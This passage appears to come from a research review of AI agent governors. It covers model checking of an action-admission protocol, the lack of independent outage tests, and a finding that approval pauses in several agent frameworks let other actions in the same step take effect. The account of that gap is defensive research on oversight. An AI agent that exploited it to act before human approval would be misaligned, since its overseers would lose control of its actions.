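Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, used the model checker TLC to check a protocol that decides whether to admit an agent's action partly from the agent's history. With one agent, TLC found no violations of 11 safety conditions or of four properties about how the system behaves over time. The two-agent check covered only the safety conditions and capped the length of the agents' history, but it still took 10.5 hours on a 24-core computer and explored about 4.3 billion distinct states. Adding agents therefore soon makes an exhaustive check impractical, and a clean result for two agents doesn't prove that the design is safe for more.

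Sharma's much smaller model does include network partitions. Checking it revealed no forbidden actions, but that can't show whether a real governor's timers and network code would detect a partition.

### The lack of independent outage tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of AI agent governors during an outage. Fatmi tested Fatmi's own system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* injects faults into tool calls to test the agent, and *When Agentic Executions Fail* studies whether engineers can find a fault from a system's telemetry.

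Khan's tests of the six frameworks are the closest to a test of whether a governor fails securely, because Khan is an independent researcher and measured when actions took effect. But Khan tested the frameworks' own controls for stopping an agent, not a governor that had crashed or lost contact.

They are still a reason to distrust a control that nobody has tested from outside. Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause did not stop another action in the same step, such as the shop's email about the $120. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval request took effect during the pause.
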